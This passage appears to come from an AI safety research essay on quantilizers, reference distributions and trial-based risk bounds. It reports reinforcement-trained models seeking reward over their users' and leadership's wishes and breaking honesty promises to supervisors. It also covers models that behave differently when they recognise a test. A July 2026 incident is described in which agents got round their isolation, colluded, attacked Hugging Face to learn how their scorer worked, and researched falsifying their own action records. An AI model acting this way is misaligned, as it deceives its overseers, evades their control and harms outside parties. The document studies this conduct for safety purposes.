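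Researchers disagree about what to conclude from o3's reasoning. Some think o3 is an outlier because models from many other developers, including more capable ones, reason in something much closer to ordinary English. Others reply that those developers may have trained the reasoning text directly or started from readable examples, so their models are not evidence of what reinforcement learning does by itself. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero without such examples, and its reasoning was hard to read, so DeepSeek added fine-tuning to fix this in R1. The most garbled repetitions in o3 seem to come from its later safety training, while the changes in meaning arose during reinforcement learning for capabilities.

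Some apparent drift from human text turns out to be imitation of it. On long puzzles, DeepSeek V3.2 gradually drops verbs and spaces and abbreviates names, and it appears to be copying people's hurried notes. This shorthand probably didn't evolve to save tokens, because "Dg" takes two tokens while "Dog" takes one, and one abbreviated passage took 92 tokens when the full version would have taken 89. When the model switches to Chinese, it also occasionally writes a character that makes no sense but sounds the same as the right one, a typical mistake for a person typing Chinese phonetically.

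These results suggest that most reasoning text still draws heavily on human writing. They are much weaker evidence about a model's goals, because people can also write clear notes about how to cheat. A model may also leave the relevant thoughts out of its written reasoning. Anthropic monitored the internal activity of Claude Opus 4.8 and found signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5 percent of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the written reasoning mentioned grading.

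### Whose wishes the model follows

A model that acts to help its users and a model that acts to get a high score behave identically as long as helping users earns the high score. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to tell them apart. They fine-tuned two copies of the same model on invented articles, memos and transcripts. One copy's documents stated that the automated grader scores one coding style higher and that OpenAI's leadership prefers another. The other copy's documents swapped the two styles. The model is a reward-seeker to the extent that each copy then writes code in the style its documents link to the grader.

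The method requires documents in which the two authorities' preferences conflict. When the documents described only one authority, models inferred that the others would agree. One model trained to please OpenAI's leadership was given documents saying that European law favoured a certain style. It inferred that the leadership would want to obey the law, and adopted the style. When the preferences conflicted, the method correctly identified whom each of three models had been trained to please.

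The researchers then applied it to versions of o3 from different points in its reinforcement learning, all before safety training. On average across 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader against users and leadership, though the strength of this trend varied between tests. When the conflict did not involve the grader, the results changed little.

In another experiment, the model had promised its supervisor to be honest but could finish a task only by breaking the promise. The table shows how often it broke the promise under each description of the grader in the documents. The last column is the odds of breaking the promise in the first case divided by the odds in the second.

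| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Ratio of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 2.1 |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 68 |

When the grader seemed to reward honesty, the late version kept its promise more often than the early one. An ordinary honesty test, in which honesty is obviously what is wanted, could therefore rank the late version as more trustworthy.

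This is the best evidence that reinforcement learning can change a model's motives, but it does not show that the new motives are inhuman. Employees also break promises when their bosses reward results, and nobody knows how many would do so in this situation. A defender of persona selection could say that training had selected the persona of an ambitious test-taker. The documents may also have influenced the models in other ways. Both sets made the early version break promises much less often than before, probably because they drew attention to honesty.

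Schoen and Nitishinskaya add evidence from o3's written reasoning. On alignment tests, the share of responses in which o3 mentioned that it might be in such a test rose from 2 to 20.6 percent over a part of its training that included no alignment tests. They also looked for the malicious character that appears in models trained on insecure code, and did not find it. This is some evidence against the simplest persona explanation of o3's misconduct, which is that training selects a malicious character. The evidence fits better with a growing general habit of working out what earns reward. Højmark and colleagues expect more training to strengthen this habit because it is useful in many environments.

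### What the July 2026 incident shows about motive

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The best evidence about their motives is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), in which outside researchers examined about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack.

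Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the benchmark. They looked for a general way to get a passing score anyway, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked. They also researched ways to falsify the records of their own actions. In the cases METR examined, their stated aim was always to deceive the scorer rather than human readers, as one would expect from reward-seekers.

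But the agents' reasoning also resembled human reasoning in some ways. They were excited to discover one another. They recognized that the attack was unethical and outside their assignment, but joined because they thought the research would be useful to the group and were inclined to help their "peers". Some ran experiments that risked failing their own tasks so that others could learn from the results. An agent that cared only about its own score would not do this, though the sacrifice was often small. Recruiters looked for agents with little time left, and told at least one that it had no chance of a valid score anyway.

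Loyalty to peers and a desire to pass a test are both familiar human motives, so the incident does not rule out persona selection. But the agents' conduct is much harder to call typical of humans. Of 533 agents that had been exchanging messages for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 percent soon took part. It is hard to believe that nine in ten security professionals would attack an outside company to find out how their exam was marked. But the agents ran on only a few models and read each other's messages, so they are not hundreds of independent cases.

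This dependence matters for the guarantee because a bound for a single agent does not cover an attack that needs several. If an attack needs ten agents, and each is ten times as likely as a person to join, given what the others have done, the whole attack is ten billion times as likely as it would be with ten people.

METR did not study how training had produced the behaviour, so its account cannot show whether reinforcement learning diluted a human-like character or built something new. The investigators also relied heavily on AI agents to analyse the records, though they describe these agents as often unreliable. They could not tell what parts of some reasoning passages meant.

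### Why average behaviour reveals little about rare behaviour

OpenAI's evaluation launched tens of thousands of agents, and at most about 6 percent of them joined the exchange of messages. Almost all the agents that had settled into the exchange took part in the attack. The average rate of misconduct across all agents doesn't show this difference between them and the rest.

Schoen and Nitishinskaya found a similar spread. When tested on an impossible coding task, the released version of o3 reasoned about graders or oversight in 58.3 percent of responses. Manual review of samples from real use of other models confirmed such reasoning in about 0.01 percent of OpenAI's internal coding conversations and 0.03 percent of ChatGPT's turns.

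As an invented example, suppose a real opportunity for catastrophe arises once in a million conversations. A person would take it one time in a thousand, or once in a billion conversations, while a trained model would take it nine times in ten. The model would be 900 times as dangerous as the person, but the two could behave identically in all other conversations. A sample of 100,000 conversations has only about a 10 percent chance of including even one opportunity. To show from ordinary use that the model's rate is no worse than the person's, a developer would need about three billion conversations without a catastrophe.

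Creating the opportunity on purpose takes far less work. If the model declined it in 3,000 realistic tests, the developer could be fairly confident that it takes such opportunities no more than one time in a thousand, the same rate as the person. This works only for opportunities that someone has thought of, and only if the model behaves in the tests as it would in reality. The late version of o3 usually kept its promise only when the grader seemed to reward honesty, so a model might pass all 3,000 tests only because it detected what they reward.

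## Choosing a reference distribution that can carry the guarantee

Taylor's theorem requires a reference distribution whose expected cost is known to be low. Human conduct became the usual choice because people rarely cause catastrophes, but any other distribution with a known low cost would work as well, even if it didn't resemble human conduct.

### What a reference has to offer

The reference must contain answers that work, as well as having a low probability p of catastrophe. If a fraction s of its outputs work, a quantilizer with q = s always succeeds, and its risk of catastrophe is at most p/s. A reference with a lower p can therefore be the worse choice if its outputs rarely work.

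We also need to know p. If a process has run n times independently without a catastrophe, the probability of that outcome was (1 − p)^n. This falls below 5 percent once p exceeds about 3/n, so 3/n is a 95 percent upper limit on p. One catastrophe in n runs raises the limit to about 4.7/n. The rule works equally well for people and models.

If the deployed system differs from the reference, the factor M from the M/q bound also applies. The table sets out five candidates.

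| Reference | Evidence that its cost is low | Usefulness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current pretrained model | Catastrophes are rare in human text | High | Other models wrote much of its training text |
| Model of text from before language models | Catastrophes are rare in human text | Low so far | Little data, and ordinary human faults |
| Imitator of trusted people | Those people's record | Limited by what they can do | Errors in new situations |
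| Pessimistic imitator | Their record and a theorem | The same, with pauses to ask for help | Nobody can compute it |
| Post-trained model itself | Trials | Highest | Trials may not resemble use |

### A current pretrained model

The argument from human-like plans assumes that a pretrained model learned from what people wrote. This was close to true in 2022 but is much less true now.

Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* that about 24 percent of crawlable web pages in August 2026 contained text that a language model had written or edited. They ran AI detectors on 5.1 million pages from 2019 to 2026 and corrected for the detectors' mistakes. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

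The Pew Research Center found a lower share. In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) report that a detector flagged 10 percent of English-language pages from July 2026, and over a third of those published since the release of ChatGPT. They did not correct for pages that the detector missed, which may explain part of the difference. The share is higher among new articles. The company Graphite found that AI has generated about half of those published in English since early 2025, according to Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026).

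Developers can avoid some of this text by choosing their sources. Visokay and colleagues estimate its share at 11.6 percent on the most central sites and 27.5 percent on the least central, and Pew's detector flagged only about 1 percent of .edu and .gov pages. But developers also add synthetic text on purpose.

*K2-Horizon* (2026) describes six open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence. Their developers generated about 10 trillion synthetic tokens for pretraining and did not check most of this data for correctness. Four of the models trained on 22 trillion tokens in total, and nearly 17 percent of the corpus consists of attempts to solve problems with explicit reasoning. The developers wanted to "expand the model's support beyond natural data", which means giving real probability to text that people hardly ever write. That may help later training, but it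 undermines a guarantee based on how rarely people write certain things.

Other developers do much the same. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) states that DatologyAI generated over 8 trillion synthetic tokens for Trinity Large, which trained on 17 trillion tokens. About 6.5 trillion of the synthetic tokens came from rephrasing, which presumably keeps more of the human original than writing from scratch.

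Synthetic text can be even more common in mid-training, a stage between pretraining and post-training that uses more selective data. It made up about 80 percent of the mid-training data for the model in the *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026), including reasoning written by other models. The mid-training data for K2-Horizon include records of agents at work, and the largest K2-Horizon model scored 92.5 percent on the 2026 AIME after mid-training and before any post-training. *It's All Training* (2026) merges pretraining, mid-training and post-training into one stage, using a synthetic corpus built from 58,698 Wikipedia articles. A developer who measures M from a model like these may get a reassuringly small number, because much of the shift from human text has already happened in that model.

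The models that write synthetic text may be more careful than people, but nobody knows how harmful their text is, and that harm counts toward the reference distribution in proportion to the text's share of it. If people propose some catastrophic plan once in a billion texts, models propose it once in a million, and models wrote 40 percent of the corpus, then the plan appears in the corpus about 400 times as often as in human text.

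Prompts cause trouble even for a model of purely human text. In a short forum post, Carey describes models such as GPT-3 as quantilizers with a very low q, equal to the probability that a person would write the prompt. This follows from the definition of conditional probability. If D(x) is the probability of prompt x, and D(y) is the probability of continuation y after any prompt at all, then

D(y given x) = D(x followed by y)/D(x) ≤ D(y)/D(x).

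This is the quantilizer's cap with D(x) in place of q. A 20-token prompt with a surprisal of 3 nats per token has probability e^−60, so the cap is about 10^26 even before any selection among the answers.

A developer can avoid this factor by using the distribution of human answers to each prompt as the reference. But then the developer needs to know the catastrophe rate after that prompt, which can differ greatly from the average over all human text. An overall rate of one in a billion is compatible with a rate of one in two after a prompt that occurs once in 500 million texts.

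In *Quantilizers and Generative Models* (2022), Adam Jermyn argues that if the prompt describes a good person and the developer takes one sample, the model is about as safe as a random good person, and no more capable. To get better plans, the developer can describe an extremely capable person or choose the best of many samples. Both methods favour less likely authors, such as a biologist more able than any alive today, or a deceptive AI pretending to be that biologist.

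Selecting only successful texts can make an AI their most likely author. Suppose an AI wrote one in 10,000 of the texts that fit the prompt, and that it solves the task half the time while human authors solve it once in a million attempts. About 98 percent of the successful texts then come from the AI. One in 10,000 is probably too low, now that perhaps a quarter of web pages contain AI-written text.

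Jermyn concludes that quantilizing adds little to a generative model. At q = 0.01, it takes a hundred samples to gain less than seven bits of selection, and a larger model might achieve the same improvement with less compute. A commenter replied that quantilizers only need to be safer than systems that optimize without a trusted distribution. The commenter also considered an unsafe training distribution a bigger problem than the loss of safety from selection. The growth of synthetic text makes that view more plausible. The commenter suggested training a student model on the selected outputs to reduce the sampling needed. But the student might not stay within the quantilizer's cap, and a participant in a discussion on the research organization Forethought's newsletter calls training a quantilizer an open problem.

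### Text from before language models

Training only on older documents avoids most AI-written text. Several groups have built such models, mainly for historians and forecasters who need a model that has not read about later events. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) presents a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on a corpus of 54 billion tokens from 1700 to 1913. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) presents a model of nineteenth-century Polish, and *Lüshi-1840* (2026) presents one of classical Chinese.

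These models cannot yet do most of the work that people want from AI. When Levine and colleagues showed example Python programs to models trained on pre-1931 text, the models could write only one-line programs or make small changes to the examples. One turned the encoder for a simple cipher into a decoder by replacing a plus sign with a minus sign. TypewriterLM answered 43.3 percent of easy school science questions correctly, compared with 77.4 percent for the modern Qwen3-4B. On harder questions it scored 27.9 percent, close to chance. A quantilizer over such a model would need a tiny q for any serious task, and the bound p/s would be useless.

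A safety guarantee does not need such an early cutoff. Visokay and colleagues estimate that the share of AI-written pages was near zero before 2022, so a web crawl from 2021 would be almost entirely human-written and include modern science and code. Models with recent cutoffs already exist. *Wieszcz-XIX* mentions ChronoGPT, which has a version for every year from 1999 to 2024. But Luo and colleagues note that the largest model in these families has only 4 billion parameters. For anyone who wants a human reference, the simplest improvement is probably to train a larger model on text up to 2021.

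Filtering by date is unreliable, however. talkie can produce some details of the Second World War and the United Nations. Luo and colleagues traced TypewriterLM's answer about the American Civil Rights Act of 1964 to a publication series that began before 1913 and carried the date of its first volume. A small leak of AI-written text would affect the reference only in proportion to its share, so it would matter less than the large amounts in current corpora.

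Modern AI can also influence these models when developers turn them into assistants. Levine and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge talkie's answers during training, and an earlier version of talkie came out of training writing in listicles. For TypewriterLM, Luo and colleagues allowed only answers whose words appeared in the historical source, apart from a short list of function words. Claude still wrote the questions for their smaller set of examples.

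Older text can be unsafe even though people wrote it. Levine and colleagues warn that talkie reflects the values of its sources and can produce offensive outputs. Stories of machine rebellion are also older than computers. Robots kill almost everyone in Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, published in 1920.

An evaluator could still use a model of older text to calculate how probable a modern model's outputs are under human writing, since this doesn't require the older model to solve anything. With a very early cutoff, however, the result would depend heavily on period style. When Luo and colleagues rewrote multiple-choice questions about everyday activities in old-fashioned prose, Qwen3-4B's accuracy fell from 66.2 to 54.0 percent, while TypewriterLM's rose from 36.2 to 40.0 percent. A 2021 cutoff would remove most of this problem.

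### An imitator of trusted people

Human text includes the work of careless and malicious authors. A developer could instead choose trustworthy people, record them at work and train an imitator on the recordings. Their record would also put an upper limit on p, the rate at which their decisions cause disasters. Suppose 1,000 engineers each make 100 decisions a day for 250 days, or 25 million decisions in total, without causing a certain kind of disaster. If the decisions are independent, the 95 percent upper confidence limit on p is 1.2 in ten million. Using that limit, a 0.01-quantilizer over the engineers' decisions would have a risk of at most 1.2 in 100,000 per decision.

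The choice of people matters a lot. If one of the 1,000 engineers would cause a disaster once in 1,000 decisions, the group's rate is at least one in a million, however careful the other 999 are.

A very good imitator of one person leaves a quantilizer little to select from. If the imitator assigns 99.99 percent probability to one reply, all other replies together have a probability of one in 10,000. A 0.01-quantilizer can raise that to at most one percent, so it gives the expected reply at least 99 percent of the time. It is about as safe as the person, but hardly more useful. A poor imitator offers more variety, but that variety comes more from its errors than from anything the person might do.

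One proposed answer is that people usually pass over a plan because they didn't think of it, and only sometimes because they judged it bad. The developer could therefore slightly vary the person's circumstances, such as the order of the options, the temperature of the room or some random words she has just read, and collect the actions that the imitator predicts. Some of these changes can make a particular decision worse, such as changing the temperature when she is deciding whether to wear a jacket.

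Language models partly avoid the puzzle because their only input is the text, which doesn't fully reveal what the writer was thinking. A well-calibrated model therefore spreads its probability over what she might write in many states of mind. If the developer invents new circumstances, the writer's clean record may not apply, because it covers only situations she has actually been in.

The record also covers only the people's behavior. Their imitator can give noticeable probability to things they would never do, especially in new situations. Cohen and colleagues propose a different kind of imitator to address this.

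### An imitator that asks for help

The proposal comes from Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*. Their imitator keeps a list of possible models of the demonstrator, each with a weight. It updates the weights by Bayes' rule whenever the demonstrator acts, and chooses each action as follows:

1. It ranks the models by weight and keeps every model whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all the models ranked above it, where α is a small number that the developer chooses.
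2. It gives each action the lowest probability that any of the remaining models gives it.
3. These probabilities add up to less than one when the models disagree. With the probability left over, it asks the demonstrator to choose.

With α at one in a billion, the imitator would keep both models from the earlier clerk example. The second model has a millionth of the honest model's weight, and in it the clerk pays himself at the first foreign invoice. The models agree about invoices in pounds, so the imitator handles those without asking the clerk. When the first foreign invoice arrives, the honest model assigns zero probability to theft and the second assigns zero to honest approval, so the imitator assigns zero to both actions and asks the clerk. If he approves the invoice honestly, that rules out the second model.

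The safety guarantee depends on the true model of the demonstrator staying on the shortlist. If that model starts with weight w, the probability that it always stays there is at least 1 − α/w. With α at a thousandth of w, this is at least 99.9 percent. As long as the true model is on the list, the lowest probability that any listed model assigns to an action can't be higher than the demonstrator's own.

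Cohen and colleagues use this to repair the KL penalty. A policy's divergence from the demonstrator is never larger than its divergence from the pessimistic imitator, so a limit on the second also limits the first. The same reasoning works for quantilizers. Write ν(a) for the pessimistic probability of an action or a whole episode, and H(a) for the demonstrator's. If a policy keeps Q(a) ≤ ν(a)/q, then

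Q(a) ≤ ν(a)/q ≤ H(a)/q.

This restores Taylor's bound relative to the demonstrator, without the factor M, for episodes that the policy finishes without help. A KL limit is still weaker than this cap, even when measured from a real person.

In a small test, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda simulated a travel agent who recommends restaurants to three fussy clients. Clients quit if it becomes clear that the recommendations don't follow the mixture they want. The imitator started with about half a million possible models of the agent. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, it asked for help about 487 times per run, or on roughly 4 percent of the recommendations, and no client quit.

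The general theorems guarantee far less than this. One of them limits the probability of an event that would be rare under the demonstrator, counting both the imitator's own actions and those the demonstrator takes when asked. Selective asking can multiply an action's probability under the demonstrator alone by up to one plus the probability of asking, and these factors compound over many steps. With the travel example's settings and equal starting weights, the theorem limits an event's probability over a single step only if that probability is below about e^(−6 × 10^16) under the demonstrator. It shows that such a limit exists but gives no usable figure for a one-in-a-billion catastrophe.

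Requests for help become rarer over time because the expected sum of the cubed probabilities of asking is finite. An imitator that asks with probability 1/√t at step t would meet this condition, but it would ask about 2,000 times in its first million steps and never stop entirely.

The method is hard to use. The developer has to include the true model of the demonstrator on the list and guess its starting weight to set α. The theorem on rare events also assumes that the world reacts to an action the same way whether a person or a machine chose it, which is doubtful if attackers treat the two differently. The biggest obstacle is that nobody knows how to compute the imitator, or a good approximation to it, at the scale of a language model. Cohen and colleagues suggest that training several models side by side might be a start, but they are reluctant to rely on this where catastrophes are possible,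 unless there is a strong argument that the models cover every serious possibility. If all the models missed the same possibility, they would agree and the imitator would not ask for help.

Even an exact version might be inconvenient. If the models disagree about everything, every action gets zero probability and the system only asks questions. Cohen and colleagues expect that a system built this way could somewhat outperform people, but they offer no way to reach the highest levels of ability.

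### The post-trained model with its cost measured

A developer can also use the post-trained model as its own reference. The factor M is then one, whatever training did to the model, and the developer estimates p from trials. After a million clean trials, the 95 percent upper limit on p is 3 in a million, so a quantilizer with q = 0.01 that samples from this model has a risk of at most 3 in 10,000. To lower the limit on the quantilizer's risk to one in ten million, the developer would need 3 billion clean trials.

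The developer could instead test the quantilizer directly. At a hundred samples per answer, a million samples give only 10,000 quantilized answers, and if all of those are clean, the limit is again 3 in 10,000. Reviewers would check 10,000 answers instead of a million. But the result applies only to the utility function that picked those answers, whereas trials of the underlying model cover any utility function a user might choose later.

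These figures hold only if the trials resemble real use. If one real request in a thousand is of a kind that no trial covered, all of those requests could end badly, so the limit rises from 3 in 10,000 to 13 in 10,000. Trials also have to last as long as real episodes and give the model the same tools. An agent that behaves well in a ten-minute sandbox trial may not encounter a situation that prompts bad behavior until the third day of a real project.

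The model must also behave in trials as it does in use, and the promise-keeping tests on o3 gave reason to doubt this. If the model recognizes 99 percent of a million trials as tests and behaves well in them for that reason, only the other 10,000 are evidence of how it ordinarily behaves. The limit on p is then 3 in 10,000, and the limit for the quantilizer is 3 percent. Even this correction is a guess, because the developer usually does not know which trials the model recognized. More trials of the same sort would not help if the model recognizes all of them.

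Independence can fail too. A million runs across 1,000 scenarios are weak evidence about a fault that appears in one scenario in 2,000, because there is about a 60 percent chance that none of the 1,000 contains it. Agents that share messages, as the agents in the July 2026 attack did, can all fail at once.

Reviewers also have to recognize the harm. If they notice it only half the time, the limit doubles to 6/n. If the harm is a hidden software flaw that nobody would find for years, their chance of noticing it may be close to zero, and the trials then prove almost nothing. Relying on reviewers therefore loses a real advantage of Taylor's original argument, which covers harms that nobody has written down. The trials also bound only how often a harm occurs, not how bad it is.

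The result no longer covers the model after any further training. The developer must then repeat the trials or show that the new model's density ratio relative to the tested one is small. If that ratio is at most 10 for every harmful output, a limit ten times the old one holds for the new model.

### A procedure for choosing

For most deployed systems, the post-trained model is the only candidate for which anyone can currently produce a figure. A human reference is worth the extra trouble when trials can't reproduce the harm or reviewers can't recognize it. The best human references would be text from before 2022 or the work of vetted people. A developer could proceed as follows:

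1. Name the harm, and decide whether to count it per response, per episode or per year of use.
2. For each candidate, estimate how often it causes the harm and how often it does the job, and prefer the one with the lowest p/s.
3. Write down the evidence for p, including the number of clean trials or decisions, who judged them and which situations they covered.
4. If the deployed model is not the reference, limit the density ratio between them over whole episodes. If nobody can do this, choose another reference.
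5. Count every form of selection since the measurement of p, including unusual prompts, best-of-n sampling and further training, and multiply the limit on p by the total factor.
6. State each assumption that no one has tested, next to the final figure.

A developer who chose the post-trained model might then write: "Reviewers found no attempt to disable monitoring in one million independent trials, drawn at random from last month's requests. When the system picks the best of a hundred answers, we are 95 percent confident that it attempts this in at most 3 of every 10,000 requests. This assumes that future requests will be similar, that the reviewers would have noticed every attempt, and that the model behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. We have not shown that the last assumption holds, and we make no claim about other harms."
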